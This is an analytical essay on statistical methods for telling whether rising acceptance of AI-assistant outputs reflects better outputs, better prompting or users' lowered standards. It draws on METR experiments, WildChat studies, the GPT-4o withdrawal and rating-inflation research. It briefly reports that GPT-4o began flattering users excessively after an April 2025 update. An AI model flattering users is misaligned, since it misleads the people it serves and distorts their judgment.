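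Suppose the remaining users with the feature are ranked by acceptance rate and split into fifths, which accept 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95% of outputs, for an average of 78%. The remaining users without the feature average 75%. Dropping the lowest fifth raises the feature group's average to 82.5%, and dropping the highest lowers it to 73.75%. The feature's effect on people who would have stayed with or without it is therefore between -1.25 and +7.5 percentage points. Sampling error would widen this range.

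The method requires the feature to affect staying in only one direction. If memory kept some users and drove away others who found it intrusive, the trimmed group would still not match the comparison group. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds With Multilayered Sample Selection* (Kroft, Mourifié and Vayalinkal, 2024) covers a related case, in which training changes which firm people work for as well as whether they work. Users who move to another product instead of leaving altogether may raise a similar problem.

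Worst-case bounds put the effect of Job Corps on wages four years after assignment anywhere between -75% and +80%. Lee's trimming narrowed that range to between -3.7% and +11.2%, even with sampling error included. But an ordinary trend in acceptance has no randomly assigned comparison group, so Lee bounds don't apply to it directly.

### Asking the people who left

The most direct remedy is to contact a random sample of former users. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of software developers, illustrates why their answers matter. In its survey, 82.3% of respondents said AI coding tools had increased their productivity, but a developer with more than ten years' experience who had stopped using AI gave a different account.

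To estimate the data missing from an acceptance trend, the analyst needs to know which outputs former users would accept now. The survey could ask them to judge a few typical ones. A general question about satisfaction wouldn't provide that information. In the permanent case, former users would accept 64.3% of outputs on average. Combining this with the remaining users' 80.8% gives 0.65 × 80.8 + 0.35 × 64.3 = 75%, the correct figure.

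Some former users won't reply. If 70% of the sample do, the analyst can either assume that the nonrespondents would have answered similarly or apply worst-case bounds to them alone. Nonrespondents represent 30% of the 35% who left, or 10.5% of the original users. If the acceptance rate among those who reply is again 64.3%, the bounds for all original users run from 68.3% to 78.8%, narrower than the original 52.5% to 87.5%. Repeatedly trying to reach a few hundred people may therefore be a better use of the budget than emailing everyone once.

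### METR's missing developers

People can also drop out because they like AI too much, as happened in a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks in early 2025 when they could use AI tools (confidence interval +2% to +39%). It began a second experiment in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider the new results unreliable.

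The experiment covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. Developers chose and submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. For returning developers, the estimated change in task time with AI was -18%, with an interval from -38% to +9%. For new developers it was -4%, with an interval from -15% to +9%, so both intervals include zero.

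A growing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Randomisation made the AI and no-AI tasks comparable within the experiment, but it couldn't correct for the people and tasks that never entered it.

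METR argues that the missing developers and tasks are those where AI was expected to help most, so the true speedup is probably larger than the estimate. Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI shortens half of them by 40% and the other half by 4%. If developers submit only the second kind, the measured speedup will be 4% instead of 22%. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, their absence would also make AI look less helpful than it was.

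The argument depends on developers being able to predict where AI helps, but METR's first study found their estimates of their own speedup unreliable. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some support. It found a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, against 5% on the rest. But TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD also calculated a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed, but offered this as a rough illustration, not a best guess.

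The change from +19% to -18% is a misleading measure of how much the returning developers changed, because the first figure covers everyone in the first study and the second covers only the ten who came back. A better measure would compare the -18% with the same ten developers' results from early 2025. That comparison could still mislead if they returned because AI had happened to work unusually well or badly for them the first time.

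METR's proposed redesigns address different parts of the problem. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding their own, but people could still refuse to take part. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also make developers less selective about the tasks they submit, but it would make refusals more common and estimates less precise.

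METR is also pursuing approaches that don't require anyone to give up AI. It plans to keep testing how well AI agents complete tasks on their own. Amy Deng at METR has also examined 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code to see whether such transcripts could put an upper limit on productivity gains. Using transcripts avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but it provides no matching tasks done without AI for comparison.

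People answering questionnaires have to imagine that comparison. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew from its earlier research that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

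## Separating model upgrades from changes in users

Even if nobody leaves, acceptance can change because the company replaces the model. An upgrade often reaches most users on the same day, which leaves few people on the old version for comparison. Upgrades also rarely improve performance equally on every task. A typical comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions to ChatGPT's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, called the new model's performance "uneven". If acceptance rises by 8 points on code and not at all on letters, the regression needs a separate constant for each pair of version and task instead of one per version.

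Upgrades also change what people expect and who uses the product. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared Reddit posts from before and after model releases. When GPT-4o came out, the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points, mainly because OpenAI had demonstrated features that people couldn't use yet. When DeepSeek released R1, posts about its models rose from 119 to 2,253, which the researchers attribute to a newly expanded audience. Claude 4 came out with the general release of Claude Code, so its users got a new model and a new way of working at the same time.

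### Why steady change with tenure disappears

One way to adjust for upgrades is to give every calendar month its own constant, which absorbs anything that affects all users equally in that month. Leaving tasks aside, the regression for user *i* in month *t* is then

acceptance = αᵢ + λₜ + β*T*ᵢₜ + error, with *T*ᵢₜ = *t* − *s*ᵢ,

where λₜ is the month's constant, *T*ᵢₜ is the user's tenure and *s*ᵢ is the month of sign-up. Because tenure is exactly the date minus the sign-up date, this regression cannot estimate β. The table shows why, using two invented cohorts.

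| Signed up | Observed in | Tenure in months | Acceptance rate | Explanation A: only tenure matters | Explanation B: only the model improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | April | 3 | 76% | 70 + 6 | 76 |
| January | July | 6 | 82% | 70 + 12 | 76 + 6 |
| April | April | 0 | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| April | July | 3 | 76% | 70 + 6 | 70 + 6 |

In explanation A, everyone's acceptance rate starts at 70% and rises 2 points with each month of tenure. In explanation B, users don't change, but the January cohort has always been 6 points more lenient, and a better model adds 6 points for everyone between April and July. Both explanations fit all four rows exactly. So does a third, in which users become stricter by 1 point a month, the model adds 3 points a month, and the January cohort starts out 9 points more lenient.

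More generally, for any number *m*,

(β + *m*)*T*ᵢₜ + (λₜ − *mt*) + (αᵢ + *ms*ᵢ) = β*T*ᵢₜ + λₜ + αᵢ,

because the added terms sum to *m*(*T*ᵢₜ − *t* + *s*ᵢ), which is zero. Collecting more users or more months doesn't help.

Sociologists and epidemiologists call this the age-period-cohort problem. A person's age is the current year minus their birth year, so the linear effects of age, calendar time and cohort can't be separated from the data alone. In *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, Fosse and Winship (2019) review attempts to solve the problem and warn that panel data have it too. Comparing age groups at one date gives the age slope minus the cohort slope, while following a single cohort gives the age slope plus the calendar-time slope. In the table, both comparisons give 2 points a month, and neither shows how much of that is due to tenure.

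The straight-line part of the tenure effect is the only part that can't be estimated. According to *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019), researchers have known at least since a 1983 paper by Holford that they can estimate the bends. Suppose that between June and July acceptance rises by 4 points among people who joined in June and by 1 point among people who joined in January. If the upgrade helped both groups equally, the tenure effect is 3 points higher in the first month than in the sixth. But the effects in those two months could be 4 and 1, 3 and 0, or 0 and -3, depending on how much the upgrade helped.

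*Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (Okubo, 2026) proves the same result for surveys, where answering questions repeatedly can change people's answers. One remedy is to assume that the effect levels off after a certain tenure. If it has levelled off by the sixth month, the effects above must be 3 and 0, and the upgrade added 1 point. However, the data cannot confirm this assumption, because they cannot distinguish a flat effect from one that rises steadily. The assumption is especially awkward here because a slow, steady fall in standards is one of the things the analyst is looking for.

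Okubo also shows that widely spaced cohorts lose more information. An analyst who samples only people who joined in January, April, July and October also cannot detect any pattern that repeats every three months of tenure. Sampling every month's sign-ups avoids this.

Counting conversations instead of months breaks the exact link between tenure and the calendar. Okubo finds a similar advantage in the US Current Population Survey, which interviews households for four months, leaves them out for eight, and then interviews them for four more. With this schedule, an effect that builds up per interview looks different from one that builds up per month. But assistant users, unlike the survey's households, choose when to pause. If satisfied users have more conversations, acceptance will appear to rise with experience even if experience has no effect.

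### Version effects and same-day comparisons

Replacing the month constants with one constant per model version makes it possible to estimate β again. A version's constant doesn't change while that version is in use, so the regression attributes any steady change between upgrades to tenure. If the two cohorts in the table had used one version from April to July, the regression would attribute the whole 6-point rise to tenure.

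This assumes that nothing else drifts while a version is in use. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that negative posts about OpenAI's models became steadily more common in the roughly 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while positive ones became rarer. The cause could be rising expectations or a change in who was posting. A similar drift in an assistant's log would lower β and could hide a fall in standards.

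Version labels can also hide changes in the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and users complained that it had begun to flatter them excessively. A log that recorded only "GPT-4o" would show no upgrade that month. Analysts inside a company should use the dates of all deployed changes, including changes to the instructions the model receives.

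Comparing new and long-standing users on the same day holds the model version fixed without constants. As in the comparison of age groups, the result is the tenure slope minus the cohort slope, so it equals the tenure effect only if successive cohorts were equally lenient when they joined. If a version lasts several months, the analyst can check this by comparing the first-month acceptance rates of people who joined early and late in that period.

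Even a rough limit on how much starting leniency differs between cohorts can help bound the tenure effect. Suppose acceptance on a given day is 2 points higher for each extra month of tenure, and the analyst is confident that starting leniency changes by at most half a point from one monthly cohort to the next. The tenure effect is then between 1.5 and 2.5 points a month, provided that the long-standing users who remain are still representative of their original cohorts.

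### When users choose the model

Some companies offer several models at once, so an analyst can compare acceptance between them in the same month. The comparison is misleading if users choose the model themselves. On paid Claude.ai accounts, Sonnet was the default, so using Opus generally required a deliberate choice. Opus handled 55% of computing tasks on those accounts but only 45% of educational ones.

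Suppose that computing and educational tasks are equally common, and that users accept 70% of Opus's outputs on computing and 90% on education, against 65% and 85% for the other models. With Anthropic's shares, computing makes up 55% of Opus's work and 45% of the other models' work. The average acceptance rate is then 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 90 = 79% for Opus and 0.45 × 65 + 0.55 × 85 = 76% for the others, a difference of 3 points even though Opus is 5 points better at both kinds of task.

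Standardising by task fixes this example, but people may also choose Opus for the harder work within each category. Anthropic found that Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every additional $10 in the hourly wage of people who normally do the task. User constants, which compare each user only with themselves, don't solve the problem either. Someone who turns to Opus only after Sonnet has failed gives it their hardest requests, which can lower Opus's acceptance rate.

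Zhu and colleagues found that people experimented with their wording again after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The finding comes from 246 users of WildChat, which offered both models side by side, who chose to try GPT-4. The study compared how much each person's last few GPT-3.5 requests differed from one another with how much they differed from that person's first few GPT-4 requests. The difference between models was larger, about as large as among beginners. The new model may have prompted the experimentation, but people may also have switched because they had a new kind of task.

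### Staggered releases and event studies

In a staggered release, the company gives different groups the new version on different dates. The groups still waiting show what would have happened without the upgrade. If acceptance rises from 76% to 84% in the first group and from 70% to 72% in a group still on the old version, the upgrade added an estimated 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if paying customers go first but much more plausible if the company sets the order at random.

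An *event study* extends the comparison to many groups and months:

acceptance = αᵢ + λₜ + Σ τₕ × *D*ₕ + error,

where *D*ₕ is 1 if the user is *h* months past the upgrade and 0 otherwise, with negative values of *h* for the months before it. Each τₕ gives the difference from the month just before the upgrade. The values for earlier months should be close to zero. The later ones show whether the effect appears at once, fades or keeps growing, as the trend in rated Claude conversations did after the Claude 4 models appeared.

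*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) sets out two main assumptions: all users would have followed parallel trends without the upgrade, and nobody reacts to the upgrade before it arrives. The paper also shows that a version of the tenure problem returns, because months since the upgrade equal the date minus the upgrade date. If everyone is eventually upgraded and the regression allows effects both before and after the upgrade, it cannot estimate a straight-line trend in τₕ. Some statistical software drops one of the constants without warning and reports estimates anyway, which can create a false trend before the upgrade. Either ruling out effects before the upgrade or keeping some users on the old version throughout solves the problem.

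A simpler regression with a single "upgraded or not" variable can also give a wrong estimate, because it may give negative weight to some of the upgrade's long-run effects if the effect grows over time. An alternative is to estimate the user and month constants only from conversations before each user's upgrade, use them to predict the user's acceptance rate without the upgrade, and average the differences between the actual and predicted rates.

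Release dates that depend on tenure cause another problem. Okubo shows that if everyone moves to the new model after three months of use, any bend in the tenure effect will appear as a change before the upgrade, even though nobody anticipated the upgrade.

Event studies measure the effect of the upgrade. The month constants absorb a slow fall in standards that affects everyone equally, so the analyst needs another method to find it.

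### Keeping a random group on the old model

A holdback gives the analyst a group whose model doesn't change. Suppose a company keeps a random 5% of users on the old version for six months. Both groups accept 75% of outputs at the start. At the end, the holdback accepts 78% and the upgraded users accept 84%. Of the 9-point rise among upgraded users, 3 points would have appeared without the upgrade. The upgrade added the other 6, including any effect it had on people's prompts, tasks and expectations.

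The analyst should look for falling standards in those 3 points, although better prompting, easier tasks and departures could also explain them. The 6-point difference may also include a change in standards. If the new model's better outputs added 9 points but the model also made people more demanding, the net effect could still be 6.

The holdback works only if its members are not exposed to the new version. Some will use it at work or try a competitor's model, and then judge the old version more harshly. Others may leave because they don't have the latest model. The groups are then no longer comparable, and the analyst needs weights or Lee's trimming bounds.

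### Replaying old prompts

An analyst can also run the same old prompts through each version of the model and compare the outputs. The prompts and tasks stay fixed, so any difference comes from the model. This assumes that old prompts are a fair test of the new model, but an experiment on image generation shows how much such a test can miss.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by writing at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without telling them. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture than people with DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their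 prompts to the better model.

The silent rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, although the image model was the same. A replay should therefore run the whole product, including any hidden steps between the user and the model. It should also run each prompt several times, because outputs vary by chance. Jahani and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and averaged the images' scores.

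If acceptance in a log rises from 75% to 88%, the threshold model implies that the distance between mean quality and the user's standard grew by 0.5 standard deviations. Suppose a replay shows that the new model accounts for 0.3. The remaining 0.2 doesn't show that standards fell, because the user's prompts may also have improved. If better prompts contributed 0.3, as they roughly would with the split that Jahani and colleagues found, total quality rose by 0.6 and standards must have risen by 0.1. The calculation also requires a measure of quality on the same scale as users' judgments. Jahani and colleagues used a computed similarity between images, which doesn't show what a user would accept.

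Conversations are harder to replay than single prompts because a user's second message responds to the old model's first answer. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) dealt with this by replaying one turn at a time, giving four models from three providers the same user message, conversation history and game position, and comparing their next replies. This shows how each model continues an existing conversation, but not how the conversation would have gone if that model had been there from the start.

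Replay also requires access to the old version. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not provided a dated copy of the later version of GPT-4o, and the most recent fixed copy is from November 2024. Outsiders therefore cannot replay prompts on the version that ChatGPT users had in mid-2025.

### Breaks in WildChat when GPT changed

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used upgrade dates to study a different change in users. They suspected that models learn people's beliefs from training data and repeat them back, making people's ideas less diverse. They extracted concepts from about 838,000 WildChat conversations and measured how unrelated the concepts were, on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

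The researchers then looked at three dates on which WildChat moved to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They used a *regression kink design*, which fits separate curves to the data before and after a date and tests whether the trend changes abruptly at that date. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three dates. The researchers argue that the upgrades probably caused this because "confounders almost always change smoothly".

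A sudden change in who uses the site would violate that assumption. A new GPT version may attract people who want to test it. Because WildChat offered both model families, an upgrade to one could also draw certain tasks away from the other. The researchers could check for this by repeating the test with only users who were active before and after each date. They could also run the test on dates without an upgrade to see how often it finds a break by chance.

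Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out changes in users as an explanation by running a separate regression on the most active 1% of users, adjusting for time, language and other characteristics. All six measures of diversity fell with the number of past upgrades, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The regression covered only 181 to 272 users, depending on the measure. It also treated differences between users as random instead of giving each user a constant, so it is valid only if those differences are unrelated to the other variables.

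Some WildChat traffic comes from programs that send the same template repeatedly. If such a program starts or stops near an upgrade, diversity can change abruptly even though the people using the assistant have not changed. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others. This filter misses templates that begin with a varying name or document. Hicke and Tomlinson's filters for shared and unusually busy addresses removed far more of a larger WildChat release.

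Support for the hypothesis was stronger with templates included. The break in diversity across all concepts at the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 was significant in the full data but not after the researchers removed the templates (p = 0.15). The design therefore doesn't rule out either explanation. In their conference summary, Qiu and colleagues suggest that interaction with AI "could be subtly making our collective thoughts more uniform", but they acknowledge in the paper that they are not yet certain why diversity dropped.

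An analyst could run the same test on acceptance rates. A sudden jump would help measure an upgrade's immediate effect, but a gradual fall in users' standards would not produce a break at any particular date.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When a company replaces a model without offering a choice, users can't select themselves into the new version. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

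The protests show that people may reject a model for reasons other than the quality of its work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of negative posts on Reddit rose by 10.3 percentage points after GPT-5's release, while the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1.

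These studies cover people who chose to post, and they don't measure how often users accepted outputs. But a similar backlash in a usage log could make it look as if users were lowering their standards. Suppose acceptance drops from 75% to 68% because people resent the change, then returns to 75% as they get used to it. An analyst whose data begin just after the release would see a 7-point rise with no further upgrade, even though users had only returned to their old standard. The data should therefore begin well before a forced replacement.

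Because GPT-4o returned only for paying users, an analyst could compare them with free users. Using only the paying users who went back to it would reintroduce self-selection. Paying and free users also differ in other ways, so the analyst would need to show that their acceptance rates had moved in parallel before August.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Some users may have changed their habits or left before that date, which would violate the event-study assumption that nobody reacts early. Borusyak and colleagues recommend using an earlier event date in such cases, which here would be the date of the announcement, around the end of January.

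## Testing standards against outputs of known quality

Suppose an analyst has held the task mix constant, compared users with their own past, corrected for departures and used only months with a single model version, and acceptance still rises from 75% to 85%. The rise could come from better prompts, lower standards or both. To tell how much each contributed, the analyst needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the users' own judgment.

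### Rising ratings on a labour market

Online marketplaces face the same problem when customer ratings rise. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) studied a large website where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The work might have improved, or employers might have become more generous.

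The 2020 version of *Reputation Inflation* uses a second measure of satisfaction, the written reviews that employers left with their stars. The researchers fitted a model that predicts the stars from the words, using reviews from a short period early in the site's history. The model captures how employers at that time turned an opinion into a rating. They then applied it to all the later reviews to estimate how many stars each employer would have given under the early standards.

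Average ratings rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average predicted from the text rose by only 0.29, to 4.25. The researchers attribute the 0.29 to greater satisfaction and the remaining 0.61 (67.7% of the rise before rounding) to lower rating standards.

The estimate of this share rose from 35–45% in 2017 to more than half in the 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation*. In the abstract of the published paper, Filippas and colleagues attribute "much of the observed increase" to inflation and give no percentage. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact share.

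The method also assumes that the text closely reflects satisfaction. An employer who writes only "good job" may be mildly pleased or delighted. If the text reflects only half of a change in satisfaction, the predicted gain of 0.29 stars corresponds to a real gain of 0.58. Lower standards then account for only 0.32 of the 0.90 stars, or 36%. But if employers began to write "great" where they once wrote "good", part of the predicted gain is itself inflation, and the estimate of inflation is too low. Filippas and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound for this reason, but it could be too high if the text reflects satisfaction only loosely.

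Comparing the star ratings that accompanied identical wording is a check that needs no predictive model. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. This comparison still assumes that "terrible" meant the same thing in both years.

Private ratings helped explain why employers had become more generous. For ten months the site also asked employers for a rating that neither workers nor other employers would see. Private ratings fell over those months, while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more.

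In March 2015 the site began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches of five so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. These ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation for an anonymous score, so the researchers conclude that employers gave higher ratings because they didn't want to harm workers' prospects. As low ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, which makes employers even more reluctant to give them.

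### What carries over to assistants

This motive mostly doesn't apply to an assistant, because a chatbot doesn't lose future work when it gets a thumbs down. Filippas and colleagues also expect less rating inflation when people rate products. Their estimate therefore can't be used to determine how much of an assistant's rising acceptance comes from lower standards.

The employers were becoming less satisfied in private, so they had changed what they were willing to report, not a standard as defined here. An employer who gives four stars to work she would never pay for again hasn't lowered the quality she will accept.

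Reporting habits can also change with experience. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* found that reviewers on one platform were less likely to inflate ratings as newcomers, then passed through an "inflator" phase and a "veteran" phase. The researchers attribute this to socialisation within the platform's community. Most assistant users don't have a community like this.

The method is more useful than the result to an analyst of assistants. The analyst needs a second measure of quality, estimates how it relates to acceptance in an early period, and compares that relationship with later acceptance. But the second measure shouldn't come from the user. If someone becomes more lenient towards an assistant, her written comments will probably become friendlier along with her ratings. An analyst who used her comments to predict acceptance would then attribute the whole rise in acceptance to better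 outputs.

### Grading old and new outputs blind

Independent graders can supply the second measure. The analyst samples outputs from January and December, removes the dates and model names, and shuffles the outputs. People or a language model then grade them without being told when users received them. A *frozen grader* is a language model whose version and instructions stay the same for every output.

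The table shows an invented result for one group of users and one kind of task.

| Grade | Share of outputs, January | Share of outputs, December | Acceptance, January | Acceptance, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 10% | 45% | 53% |
| Fair | 40% | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| Good | 40% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 75% | 85% |

If users had kept January's acceptance rate for each grade, they would have accepted 0.1 × 45 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.5 × 95 = 80% of December's outputs. Better outputs therefore explain 5 of the 10 points. The other 5 come from users accepting outputs of the same grade more often, as they would if their standards had fallen.

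If the model version stayed the same all year, better prompts are the most likely reason for the better grades, although the assistant's memory of earlier conversations could also have helped. If the version changed, the analyst can run prompts from both months through one fixed model without memory and grade the results, so that any improvement comes from the prompts.

Grading each month's outputs as they arrive would undermine the comparison, because graders can change too. Human graders get used to better work or tire of grading, and companies update the language models used as graders. If graders become more lenient along with users, a fall in standards will look like an improvement in outputs. The analyst can prevent this *grader drift* by having all the outputs graded in one batch, in random order. In a study that has to run for years, graders can regrade some old outputs in every round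 to see whether their grades have changed.

Even a frozen grader can misjudge new outputs, which biases the estimated change in standards. Suppose newer outputs contain fewer invented citations, and users notice this but the grader doesn't detect it. Acceptance rises while the grades stay the same, so users appear to have become more lenient. If outputs get longer, a grader that favours long answers causes the opposite error, because its inflated grades make too much of the rise in acceptance look like an improvement in quality.

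Random grading errors make the analyst underestimate how much better outputs contributed to the change in acceptance. If half of the variation in grades is noise, acceptance will appear to rise with quality only about half as fast as it really does. In the example, the analyst would then attribute about 2.5 points to better outputs instead of 5, and about 7.5 to lower standards. Averaging several independent grades for each output reduces the noise, and the analyst can estimate how much remains from the disagreement between grades.

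Graders also need to know what the user wanted to achieve. Someone who asks for "a cover letter" may get a generic letter that deserves a high grade for that request but is useless to her. Once she learns to paste in the job advertisement, the grader has more requirements to check and may give a better letter a lower grade. Her improved prompting would then look like a drop in her standards. The analyst can reduce this problem by asking a sample of users what they wanted and giving the graders their answers.

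### Showing users the same outputs again

An *anchor item* is an output of fixed, known quality that the analyst shows to users at different times. Because the output stays the same, a change in their judgments can't come from a better prompt or a better model. The repeated comparisons between unchanged models on Chatbot Arena served a similar purpose, although the answers varied.

Outputs of middling quality make the best anchors, since the acceptance rate of an output that everyone accepts can't rise when standards fall. Suppose 40% of 1,000 users accept an output in January and 46% of the same users accept it in July. If the verdicts on the two dates were independent, the standard error of the change would be about 2.2 points, so a 6-point rise would be unlikely to occur by chance. In practice, a person's two verdicts tend to agree, which makes the estimate more precise.

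But people may recognise the item, and their reaction to it could look like a changed standard. A user who remembers a mistake from January will find it again in July without reading carefully. Others may like a text better because it is familiar, much as one participant in the companion study described near-identical replies becoming more acceptable.

To avoid showing users the same item twice, the analyst can use two outputs, A and B, for the same task. A random half of the users judge A in January and B in July, and the rest judge them in the opposite order. Suppose B is slightly better, so users accept A 40% of the time and B 50% of the time in January, and falling standards add 6 points to both by July. Acceptance rises from 40% to 56% in the first group and falls from 50% to 46% in the second. The average change is (16 − 4)/2 = 6 points, because the difference between the items cancels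 out.

Taking part in the January test may change how people judge in July. The analyst can check this with a third random group that judges its first item in July. If this group's verdicts match those of the other groups, the earlier test probably had little effect.

Some outputs lose quality even though their text stays the same. A summary of tax rules becomes wrong when the rules change, so anchor tasks shouldn't depend on current facts. But if users reject an answer only because it looks dated beside newer models' answers, their standards have risen.

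People also judge a sample answer differently from one they rely on. Someone with nothing at stake may accept a clumsy summary of a contract that she would reject if she were about to sign the contract. If this difference stays constant, it won't distort the trend. But the test could miss a decline in standards that occurs only in hurried, everyday use. Inserting flawed outputs into real conversations would be more realistic, but users might act on mistakes the company had planted.

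Anchor items can also distinguish a lower standard from less careful reading. The analyst asks users to mark any faults before they decide whether to accept the output. A user who marks the same faults in July as in January, but now accepts the output, has lowered her standard. If she marks fewer faults, she is probably reading less carefully. Asking users to mark faults may make them read more closely, so the analyst should ask only a random half of them.

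### Experiments on the length of exposure

Even a well-measured fall in standards may not be caused by using the assistant. Public attitudes to AI might be changing, for example, or people might be busier at work. To find out whether exposure is responsible, the analyst needs users whose length of exposure depends on chance.

Companies that test new features have a similar problem. They use the term *user learning* for a change in how people respond to a feature as they get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a design by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) that measures it. In the simplest version, the company randomly divides users into three groups.

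| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Old version | Old version |
| Long-exposed | New feature | New feature |
| Newly exposed | Old version | New feature |

In the second period, the long-exposed and newly exposed groups have the same feature on the same dates. If their average results differ by more than chance would explain, the longer exposure caused the difference. A longer study needs more groups, each getting the feature one period after the previous one.

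This design also avoids the age-period-cohort problem. Because the company assigns starting dates at random, the cohorts are alike on average, so comparing them on the same day gives the effect of tenure.

User learning includes every effect of exposure, so the design alone doesn't separate skill from standards. To separate them, a company could combine the design with the other tests. For example, it could release a writing feature to one random group in January and to another in June, then have both groups judge the same anchor items in June. The table shows how the long-exposed group would differ from the newly exposed one under each kind of change.

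| Effect of longer exposure | Acceptance of own outputs | Blind grades of own outputs | Acceptance of anchor items | Faults marked in anchor items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompting | Higher | Higher | Same | Same |
| Lower standard | Higher | Same | Higher | Same |
| Less careful reading | Higher | Same | Higher | Fewer |

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler estimator that needs only two groups, one with the feature and one without. It is a *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

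user learning by period *t* = (*T*ₜ − *T*₁) − (*C*ₜ − *C*₁),

where *T* is the average result in the group with the feature and *C* the average in the control group. Suppose acceptance rises from 76% to 84% with the feature and from 75% to 78% without it. The feature's immediate effect is 1 point, and user learning is 8 − 3 = 5 points.

The two-group estimate can be wrong if the feature's benefit changes with the season. A feature that mainly helps with coursework will have a larger effect once term starts, and the estimate will wrongly include that increase as learning. Hohnhold and colleagues' design avoids this error because both exposed groups have the feature during term.

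The two-group estimate is usually more precise than the estimate from staggered starts. Sadeghi and colleagues show that, with *n* users in total and a variance of σ² in each user's results, the variance of the estimate is 2*k*σ²/*n* when *k* equal groups have staggered starts. With two groups it is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between a user's results in two periods. With four staggered groups and a correlation of 0.5, the variances are 8σ²/*n* and 4σ²/*n*, so the two-group experiment needs half as many users for the same precision.

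The first few days of an experiment can be misleading. On its news page, Microsoft replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. But the gain shrank rapidly each day, and the two-group estimator also detected a decline in the effect on total clicks (p = 0.0083). The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected Outlook.com, and stopped once they learned what the button did. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying users. Acceptance of a new assistant feature could also jump or dip for a few days before it settles.

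### When people leave the experiment

Selective departure, which experimenters call *survivorship bias*, can also distort a chart of results by days of exposure. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that people who have used a feature on many days are probably the product's most loyal users.

Unstable identifiers add a second distortion. Sadeghi et al. cite Hohnhold et al. and Dmitriev et al. (2016) for the warning that people who clear their cookies can move between groups. Some users counted as newly exposed will then have had the feature for months. The analyst can reduce this error by including only identifiers that were present when the experiment began, but the sample will still lack the people who left.

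Random assignment doesn't remove survivorship bias either. By June, dissatisfied people in the January group have had five months to leave, while those in the June group have only just started. If departures followed the earlier example of 1,000 users with permanent differences, the January group would accept 80.8% of outputs and the June group 75%, even though nobody had changed.

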